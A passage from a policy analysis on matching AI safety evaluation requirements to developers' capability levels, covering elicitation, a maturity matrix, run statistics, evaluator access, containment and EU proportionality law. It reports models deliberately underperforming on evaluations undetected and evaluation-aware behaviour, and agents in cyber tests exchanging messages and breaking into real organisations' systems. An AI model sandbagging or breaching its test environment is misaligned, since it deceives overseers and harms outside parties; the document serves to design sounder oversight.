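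These remedies work best if the regulator needs less evidence to raise a developer's level than to lower it. One alarming result on a simple test is enough to ask more of the developer. A low score should reduce expectations only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one.

### Where capability tests go wrong

Serious effort is hard to prove. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), evaluators who conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability assume that they have thought of the relevant ways to cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the last assumption for misuse if they have better access than any attacker, including to versions without safety training. They see no clear way to justify it for a model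 acting on its own. Loss of control is therefore likely to be the least reliable part of the profile.

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and would halt development if the justification were inadequate. A milder option for a materiality scheme would be to keep the developer at the presumed level in that domain.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI tested a related danger by pushing Astra to evade its monitors, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. This suggests that a developer determined to get a low score might get one that outsiders couldn't easily challenge, though it doesn't show that Astra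 hides its abilities of its own accord.

Developers have a reason to want low capability scores, because each higher level costs them more money. They can choose easy tests, put little effort into elicitation or count a refusal as an inability. But they also want to market their models as capable. A developer that tells customers its model can repair a large codebase overnight will struggle to persuade a regulator that the same model can't find a software flaw. The regulator could easily compare the two claims.

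Some low scores are genuine. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's weaker cyber skills partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid training it on cyber tasks. Unlike a size-based measure, a capability-based measure gives a developer credit for such restraint. The effect may not last, though, since the next version, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

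Existing tests have too few difficult tasks to measure the most capable models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 50% of the time. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently.

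Saturation of this kind matters a great deal when a developer wants to show that its model is still below the highest threshold, but little if the model is clearly above it, because the expected level can't go any higher. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. A cautious regulator would treat an inconclusive result as reaching the threshold until somebody produced a harder test. Otherwise the developer's judgement replaces measurement, and thezvi complains that this has already happened with Anthropic's tests of autonomy.

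Outside evaluators can check only part of this. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold. Its findings bear on loss of control, leaving Anthropic to assess the other two domains.

### Three developers under both measures

Three new invented developers, unrelated to the four that illustrated the compute and revenue thresholds, show how the measures differ in practice.

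Developer A has 15 employees and $3m in revenue. It distilled a small model from a much larger one, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and plans to publish the weights. The model can help a novice break into ordinary company networks, which is level 3 in cyber, and publishing the weights raises this to level 4. The model has little biology knowledge and loses track of long tasks, so it is at level 1 in the other two domains.

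Developer B has $12bn in revenue and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that it sells for translation and customer service. It left most code and laboratory science out of the training data. The model has 200 million users but fails simplified tasks in all three domains, so it is at level 1 in each.

Developer C has $40bn in revenue and a closed frontier model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The model is at level 4 in cyber, 3 in chemical and biological weapons, and 2 in loss of control. C lets it use many tools and work unsupervised for days, which raises its loss-of-control level to 3.

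The size-based measure puts developers above both American thresholds (10^26 FLOP and $500m in revenue) at Advanced and everyone else at Foundational. The capability-based measure maps levels 1 to 4 onto Lloyd's four expected levels.

| Developer | By size, all domains | By capability: cyber | By capability: chemical and biological | By capability: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Foundational | Advanced | Foundational | Foundational |
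| B | Advanced | Foundational | Foundational | Foundational |
| C | Advanced | Advanced | Established | Established |

The size-based measure under-regulates A in the one domain where A is dangerous and over-regulates B in all three. It sets the right level of requirements for C in cyber, but one level too high in the other two domains.

Scaling requirements by size also directs effort to the wrong places. If Foundational testing takes one week per domain, Established testing ten and Advanced testing twenty, scaling by size requires 3 weeks of testing from firm A and 60 each from B and C, a total of 123. Scaling by capability requires 22 weeks from A, 3 from B and 40 from C, a total of 65. A's cyber testing increases from 1 week to 20, while total testing across the three firms falls by about half.

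These figures assume that the regulator has placed every developer correctly. If A tests its model with plain prompts and reports level 1 in cyber, it faces the same low expectations under the capability-based measure as under the size-based one. C could report level 2 in biology after a half-hearted test and face lower expectations than it would under the size-based measure. Errors in the size-based measure are at least predictable, while errors in the capability-based measure depend on how honest and skilled the testers are.

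### Testing a combined rule

Ayobami proposes one way to combine the two. The full safety requirements would apply to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the regulator could decide case by case to apply the requirements to a developer, for example because its model could plan autonomously or was focused on advanced cyber operations. The Federal Reserve has similar discretion over banks just below its main size threshold.

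This rule covers C but misses A, whose 3 × 10^23 FLOP is below the lower limit. It would cover A only if it also counted the larger model's training compute. It also applies in full to B and gives B no way to show that its model is harmless. The rule makes both mistakes because it uses compute to decide whether a model's capability is assessed at all.

A second rule, put together here from the remedies above, starts by looking at everyone.

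1. Every developer runs cheap screening tests before it releases a model or its weights, using elicitation that the regulator specifies.
2. A developer above the size threshold starts at level 4 in every domain.
3. A smaller developer starts at level 3 in any domain where its model exceeds the screening score and at level 1 in the rest, before any adjustment for access.
4. Thorough tests, which an outside evaluator checks, can then raise or lower each level.
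5. The developer repeats the process every six months, and also after a large increase in effective compute, the addition of powerful tools or a decision to publish the weights.

A's model exceeds the screening score in cyber, and its open weights raise it to level 4 in that domain. A must do 22 weeks of testing, as before. B starts at level 4 but can come down quickly, because failing easy tasks despite serious elicitation is strong evidence of a model's limits. If the outside evaluator needs four weeks per domain, B spends 12 weeks in the first round and 3 in each later one. C spends 60 weeks in the first round, and its results bring two domains down to level 3. Together, the three developers spend 94 weeks in the first round and, if nothing changes, 65 in each later one.

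The extra 29 weeks in the first round protect against a large developer that tests its systems badly, since that developer stays at level 4. Small developers aren't presumed to be at that level, so for them the rule depends on the quality of the screening. If the screening questions have leaked into training data, scores will be too high, which costs harmless firms some money but doesn't hide a dangerous model. Poor elicitation is more serious because it can hide one, so the regulator would have to repeat a sample of the tests itself.

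It would also have to know that A exists. A firm with 15 employees can upload its weights to a public website in an afternoon without telling any authority. Websites that host open models could ask for screening results first, though A could choose one that doesn't. If A publishes without screening, the later steps come too late, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

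## What more sophisticated evaluations consist of

Once a regulator has set a developer's expected level, the developer will want to know what testing that level involves. Lloyd's uses a maturity matrix to show insurers what each level involves, and an AI regulator could write one for safety evaluations. The illustrative matrix below draws on guidance and studies from 2024 to 2026 and uses Lloyd's names for the levels. No regulator appears to use one like it. Each level adds to the ones before it.

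| Area of practice | Foundational | Intermediate | Established | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Choose tests from a published list of risks | Work out with experts which steps of an attack are hardest | Tie each test to a step, and fix in advance which result would cause concern | Cover alternative routes and the next model, with outside review |
| Elicitation | Plain prompts, with a check for refusals | Varied prompts, basic tools, several attempts | A version without safety training, further training, large computing budgets | Effort to match the best-resourced likely attacker, plus a margin for later methods |
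| Realism of tasks | Question sets | Short agent tasks | Simulations of a whole attack | Simulations with active defenders, and trials with people |
| Statistical strength | One run per task | Repeated runs with error margins | Enough runs for the claim, allowing for related tasks | Analysis plan registered in advance, and replication |
| Testing of safeguards | Known jailbreaks | Many variants, against the complete product | New attacks devised by experts | Outside attackers who know the design, and planted violations to test monitoring |
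| Outside involvement and access | None before release | Queries only, for a few days | Some model internals and substantial documentation, for a few weeks | Full internals and documentation, for more than 20 working days |
| Reporting | Scores and model version | Settings, budgets and number of runs | Scores across a range of budgets, and known weaknesses | Assumptions stated, justified and reviewed by outsiders |
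| Containment of the test | Isolated machine with no real passwords or data | Full logs and a person who can stop the run | Attempts to break out of the test environment before using it | Several independent barriers, live monitoring and a plan for warning outsiders |

As at Lloyd's, the cells would be examples and not rules, and a developer could be at different levels in different rows.

### Threat modelling

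A threat model describes who might use a system to cause harm, which steps they would have to take and where they would currently get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to emerging practice among its member companies, describes three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. It needs little threat modelling and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for the abilities that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack from start to finish.

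If the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, even though each fails when tested alone. An Established developer would look for such combinations. It would also decide before testing which scores would count as crossing a capability threshold, as the AI Security Institute aims to do. Otherwise a developer can see an awkward score and then decide that it isn't high enough to matter.

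At the Advanced level, the developer also considers the model it will train next. The usual method is to look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a back door in complicated code. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this method works only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor and appears long enough after it for a test to detect the precursor first. They don't think developers can currently justify either assumption rigorously. A developer can still test more often when training brings rapid gains, and tell the regulator how large a gap it assumes between the precursor and the dangerous ability.

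### Elicitation and computing budgets

Part of elicitation is giving the model enough computing power to finish the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving models much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. When a model's working text grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. In half the runs, it was told whether each answer was right.

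| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
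| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models, but the cyber results are consistent with it. On the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Newer models also did better at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the latest models can do. In a materiality scheme, that could set the level expected of a developer too low.

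A larger budget isn't always worthwhile. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, although second and third attempts did help. An evaluator could raise the budget until the score levels off, or until the budget exceeds what a likely attacker would spend.

How much feedback a test should give the model also depends on how much a real attacker would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so a cyber test can reasonably include this feedback. Someone growing cells in a lab may wait days to find out that a step has failed, so instant feedback could make a biology test too easy.

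Running each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, can use up to about 18 billion tokens per model. A limit of 2.5 million would reduce this to less than 1 billion. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute uses the lower limit to track progress over time, because without it recent models succeed too often for the institute to calculate their time horizons. The institute accepts that this understates what the models can do. Results under a low limit are useful for comparing models on equal terms, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a model is harmless.

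For the other parts of elicitation, the Frontier Model Forum suggests adjusting the effort to the expected attacker's resources. It also recommends leaving a margin for improvement, because users often find better prompts and tools within months of release.

### Simulating an attack on a network

The AI Security Institute's network range, "The Last Ones", is an example of an Established test. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

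A score for each step is more informative than a pass or fail. Opus 4.6 never finished, but a regulator can see from the step scores that it had already got halfway. The range also tests whether a model can keep a long operation going. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test single skills, but most of its attempts at the whole network failed.

The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may report results for a weaker model than the one its customers use.

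The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that lie in front of that equipment. The failure is therefore not evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment. An evaluator who recorded only the final result would have missed this.

The networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Each model also started with access to the network. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks, but the institute says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The institute is building ranges with active defences, which would belong at Advanced level.

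Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each would cost at most $5,000 at a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, so the main expense is probably the expert time needed to build and check the range. Evaluators can then reuse the range to test other models at little extra cost, until it becomes too easy for new models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials with people cost far more. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that stood in for steps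 in making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

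The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are better evidence against a very large effect.

The study also casts doubt on question sets, because the models already scored well on biology benchmarks yet often gave the novices wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The users may account for some of the shortfall, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A more skilled attacker might get more out of the same models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

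Participants attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would exceed $450,000, excluding the cost of the laboratory and staff. The study appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended, and the companies had released stronger models by then. A developer could hardly repeat such a trial for every release. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, suggests that such studies may work better as periodic checks on the risk from AI models in general. A regulator could accept contributing to a joint annual trial as Advanced practice, then use the results to decide which scores on cheaper tests should cause concern.

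### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To lower the bound to 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of runs, so the table gives exact values.

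| Independent runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need about 470 runs with only that one failure to bring the bound back to 1%. Good safeguards can also fail the test by chance. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 300 clean runs is only 22%, so a developer should plan for many more than 300.

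The calculation assumes that each run is independent, which is rarely true. Suppose that the 300 runs consist of 30 attack methods, each tried 10 times. A model that resists a method once will probably resist it again, so the tenth attempt adds much less information than the first. Statisticians describe this with a correlation r, which is 0 if runs of the same method are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With m runs per method, the effective number of runs is approximately:

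n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If r is 1, they provide only as much as 30, and the bound is about 10%. An evaluator with money for 300 runs therefore learns more from trying new methods than from repeating old ones. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker may invent another kind.

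The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, except that evaluators count the model's successes instead of the safeguards' failures. A model that fails a task five times in a row could still succeed up to 45% of the time. But a single genuine success shows that a model *can* do something dangerous. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in three of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do so, but its success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. For the newer version, which succeeded six times, the range is about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the two results alone are weak evidence of improvement.

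Advanced practice also includes registering a study's plan in advance, so that researchers can't choose whichever analysis gives the answer they prefer. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They still had to add an easier standard for the first task on the second day, because so few people were passing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that registration may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. A regulator could allow changes as long as the developer records and explains them.

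### Safeguards

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests measured only one layer of protection. If a separate filter stopped 90% of the same requests and the two layers failed independently, only 0.85% of requests would get through both. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, so the true figure could be several times higher. From Intermediate level upwards, a developer should therefore test the complete product as well as its separate layers.

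Lists of known jailbreaks go out of date because developers train their models to resist them. At the Established level, experts devise new attacks. The AI Security Institute gives its experts either a planned scenario to work through or a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to pursue freely. It says it usually tests each scenario only once. Red-teaming of this kind could be Established for safeguards and Foundational for statistical strength. It can find a weakness that automated tests would miss, but a regulator can't learn from it how often attacks exploiting that weakness would succeed.

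Some safeguards depend on people or software noticing misuse. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in companies, proposes testing human reviewers by planting errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. An AI developer could similarly plant simulated attacks in its own traffic. If its monitors caught 60 out of 100, the developer would know that it couldn't rely on them to stop a determined attacker.

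### Outside evaluators and reporting

A developer's own testers should be separate from the people who build the model. The Frontier Model Forum says most frontier developers already do this. Outside evaluators are more independent, but what they can find depends on their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides that access into three levels, which match the Intermediate, Established and Advanced cells in the matrix.

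At AL1, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and the developer tells them very little about it. At AL2, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the developer tells them much more. At AL3, they can examine everything inside the model and train it further. Further training lets them check what an attacker could do with stolen weights, which they can't learn by asking questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a scheme that matches evaluation to materiality, with AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results.

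The three levels also help interpret the European Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a signatory that only lets evaluators ask a model questions and see its answers is following best practice, even though this is the lowest of the three levels of access.

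Time matters as much as access. The AI Security Institute and Apollo, another evaluation organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute estimates that even its light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, so an evaluator with less than a week has to leave something out.

Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by giving evaluators a controlled interface instead of the weights and recording what they do. These precautions take staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a small one.

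Outsiders who never see the model have to rely on the report. McFadyen and colleagues want developers to report a curve showing how the score rises with the computing budget, and to state the test conditions. If a developer reports only that its model solved 40% of the tasks, a regulator can't tell whether a larger budget would have raised that to 60%. The institute's range results meet much of this standard, because they give the number of runs, the token limit and the spread between the best and worst runs at each budget. At Advanced level, the developer would also include the list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review.

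### Keeping the test contained

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had been exchanging messages. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly.

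A regulator that requires more realistic tests without also requiring better containment could cause more incidents like these. An evaluator who removes a model's safety training, gives it hacking tools and lets it work for 100 million tokens has created a more dangerous system than the one customers will use. Containment should therefore be at least as sophisticated as the elicitation and the tasks, which means that a firm testing a lease-summarising model with multiple-choice questions needs almost none.

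The Frontier Model Forum recommends using sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a test can affect, and replacing dangerous tasks with harmless substitutes. Anthropic's mistake suggests that evaluators should also try to escape the sandbox themselves before they put a capable agent inside it. The messages between OpenAI's agents suggest that evaluators should test the barriers between agents as well as the one around them all. At the Advanced level, the evaluator would assume that any one barrier might fail, so it would have a second one in place and know whom to warn if both failed.

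### EnterpriseVal's grid

EnterpriseVal, the framework that uses planted errors to test reviewers, also contains a formula for deciding how thorough an evaluation should be. The framework is meant for companies, such as banks, that want to use AI in their own work, and it doesn't cover dangerous capabilities. But the formula is a worked example of how to match an evaluation's thoroughness to the stakes.

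A company rates a system's autonomy from A0 to A4 and the consequences of an error from C1 to C4. The evaluation intensity, from E1 to E4, is the average of the two numbers, rounded up:

E = (autonomy + consequence) / 2, rounded up

| | C1: internal and reversible | C2: informs a judgement | C3: changes records or decisions | C4: regulatory, customer or financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0: answers questions | E1 | E1 | E2 | E2 |
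| A1: drafts for a person to edit | E1 | E2 | E2 | E3 |
| A2: uses tools in a workflow | E2 | E2 | E3 | E3 |
| A3: takes many steps, with human checks | E2 | E3 | E3 | E4 |
| A4: acts alone, with review afterwards | E3 | E3 | E4 | E4 |

E1 requires the company to grade at least 100 units of output, such as sentences. E2 adds agreement between graders, error margins and repeated runs. E3 adds full logs, the cost of each successful task and a test of whether the system succeeds four times in a row. E4 adds deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring after launch. A system that drafts credit memos for a bank analyst is A1 and C3, so it needs an E2 evaluation. If the bank let the system act alone, it would be A4 and need an E4 evaluation.

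Ali and colleagues tried the framework on three workflows in a global bank. Writing down the requirements exposed some basic mistakes, including a plan to let one model grade its own errors. But the researchers did not record sample sizes or error margins, so the pilot does not meet the framework's own E2 standard. In the credit-memo test, one model found 80% of the required policy items. The target was above 80%, so the model did not qualify for full use under the formula. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction is meaningless without an error margin. Their sample-size rule requires about 196 independent units to measure a rate near 85% to within 5 percentage points, and more if the units come from the same documents.

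An AI regulator would have to change two parts of the scheme. One is the averaging of the autonomy and consequence ratings, which lets low autonomy cancel out high consequences. A chatbot that answers questions about biological weapons is A0 and C4, so it would need only an E2 evaluation, with no deliberate attacks and no independent validation. The regulator could instead make the consequence rating a minimum, so that any C4 system received an E4 evaluation. Autonomy could then raise the intensity but never lower it.

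The other is the test of four successes in a row. A bank needs a system that works every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding four times in a row but a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four. A safety regulator should treat this model as dangerous, even though a bank would rightly reject it as unreliable.

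## Deciding how much evaluation a regulator may require

A regulator can use a formula like EnterpriseVal's to match an evaluation's thoroughness to the stakes, but it also needs legal grounds for requiring that evaluation. EU courts can strike down a disproportionate measure, so the European Commission must be able to justify the tests it demands. Mougan and colleagues set out how it might do so. Eleven of them work for the Commission, including nine in its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity and their paper does not commit the office.

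### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply each condition to evaluations.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum of useful information about the risk. A regulator can judge this by four qualities: realism, sensitivity, connection to the risk and sound measurement. A realistic cyber test, for example, includes noisy inputs and incomplete information. A sensitive one is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that none does. These qualities are matters of degree, so the regulator has to decide case by case how much of each is enough.

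An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and how far it intrudes on the developer's business. A cheap evaluation that requires access to sensitive parts of the model could be more burdensome than an expensive one that doesn't.

Finally, an evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The word "clearly" gives the regulator some leeway. EU judges also allow the regulator discretion over complex technical questions that a court would be no better able to answer afterwards.

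Mougan and colleagues illustrate the three conditions with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each evaluation method forms a curve, because an evaluator can make it more effective by spending more, for example on larger samples or better tools. The frontier consists of the evaluations for which no other evaluation is both less burdensome and more effective. The invented tests below show how a regulator that wanted to catch at least half of all dangerous models would use the frontier.

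| Invented test | Cost | Dangerous models caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question set | €0.05m | 15% | Unsuitable |
| Simple agent tasks | €0.1m | 60% | On the frontier |
| Long question set | €0.5m | 55% | Unnecessary |
| Simulated attacks | €5m | 95% | On the frontier |

The short question set catches too few dangerous models to be suitable. The long question set is suitable but unnecessary, because the agent tasks catch more dangerous models for less money. In the balancing step, the regulator then has to choose between the agent tasks and the simulated attacks.

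Real evaluations are harder to rank, because one may be more realistic and another more statistically reliable. If the regulator considers the difference negligible, it may require only the less burdensome one. Otherwise both remain on the frontier. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a difference is negligible takes a value judgement as well as evidence. They ask researchers who develop evaluations to document how burdensome and effective those evaluations are.

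### Three tests for software flaws

The case study concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three tests, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, which range from cheap and artificial to costly and realistic. None covers every kind of cyber misuse (they leave out code-breaking, for example), but each can suit this scenario.

HonestCyberEval is cheap to run, partly because it is self-contained and uses a simple loop. BountyBench covers more stages of an attack, so the evaluator can see where a model fails. CyberGym has many more examples of the same task, which makes it more reliable but also raises its computing costs.

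Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods have versions on the frontier, so the necessity condition rules out none of them and the regulator has to choose by balancing. Their comparison is qualitative, with no measured costs or detection rates, so a developer could still dispute where each test belongs on the graph.

One proposal is for the regulator to start with HonestCyberEval, the cheap test. If a model clearly fails it, testing can stop. If the model succeeds or the result is inconclusive, the regulator can require BountyBench or CyberGym. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

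The regulator doesn't have to start with the cheapest test if it already has reason to worry. Mougan and colleagues would base the choice of test on the latest estimate of the model's risk and on how reliable that estimate is. Where no estimate exists, they would use early indicators such as the training data, the development methods, the number of potential users and whether the weights are open. Under this approach, the regulator would rely on size only until it has evidence about what the model can do.

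### Why materiality moves the balance

An invented example shows how the choice between the two frontier tests depends on materiality. A dangerous model will cause €5bn of harm unless its developer adds a safeguard that costs €50m and prevents all of it. The cheap test costs €0.1m and catches 60% of dangerous models. The costly test costs €5m and catches 95%. Neither gives false alarms, so developers add the safeguard only to dangerous models.

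If p is the chance that the model is dangerous and d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the expected cost in millions of euros is:

cost of test + p × (d × 50 + (1 − d) × 5,000)

The prior is the regulator's estimate of p before testing. A frontier model might have a prior of 2%, and a model with modest abilities a prior of 0.02%.

| | Expected cost at a 2% prior | Expected cost at a 0.02% prior |
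|---|---|---|
| No test | €100m | €1m |
| Cheap test | €40.7m | €0.5m |
| Costly test | €10.95m | €5.1m |

The costly test is much better for the frontier model, because the dangerous models that the cheap test misses add €40m to the cheap test's expected cost. For the modest model, the costly test prevents too little additional harm to justify its price. The two tests are equally good when the prior probability that a model is dangerous is about 0.28%, or one in 350.

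Whether to require the costly test depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Even with a prior of 0.02%, the test would be worth requiring if the harm were above about €70bn. A regulator should therefore hesitate to use the cheap test for an unlikely but catastrophic risk.

The cheap test in this example gives no false alarms but misses many dangerous models. HonestCyberEval is meant to miss few dangerous models but give more false alarms. A hypothetical screening test of this kind also costs €0.1m, flags 98% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Under escalation, only the flagged models take the €5m test, which catches 95% of the dangerous ones among them. The expected cost is about €8.5m at a 2% prior and €0.7m at 0.02%. Escalation is therefore the best option for the frontier model and close to the best for the modest one, so the regulator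 can use it without knowing which prior is right.

This depends on the screening test missing very few dangerous models. If poor elicitation reduced the share of these it flags from 98% to 70%, the expected cost at a 2% prior would rise to about €35m, and giving every model the costly test would be much cheaper.

### How the Code of Practice scales evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice also combines cheap tests with more thorough ones. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, mainly those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the principle that scrutiny and documentation should be proportionate to the risk at each point in a model's life, and it doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

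Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout development and after release. They choose for themselves what triggers these evaluations, for example reaching a certain amount of training compute or deciding to give the model new tools. The evaluations don't have to meet the Code's detailed standards. If the results are worrying, the signatory must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

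In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model and whenever its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

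The standards for evaluations in a full assessment are high:

- The results must be valid within the test, informative about the real world and reproducible.
- Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, and must also reflect how customers are expected to use the model.
- Evaluators need suitable expertise, enough computing power and enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 working days.
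- Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the signatory searches early and can't find a qualified one, or the model qualifies for relief.

Most of these standards are at the Established or Advanced level in the illustrative matrix, and the Code has no intermediate set for moderately risky models. Signatories agree that they will often need to use at least the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. They may use something less advanced only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. When one developer finds a better way to elicit capabilities, the others may therefore have to match it, even if their own models haven't changed.

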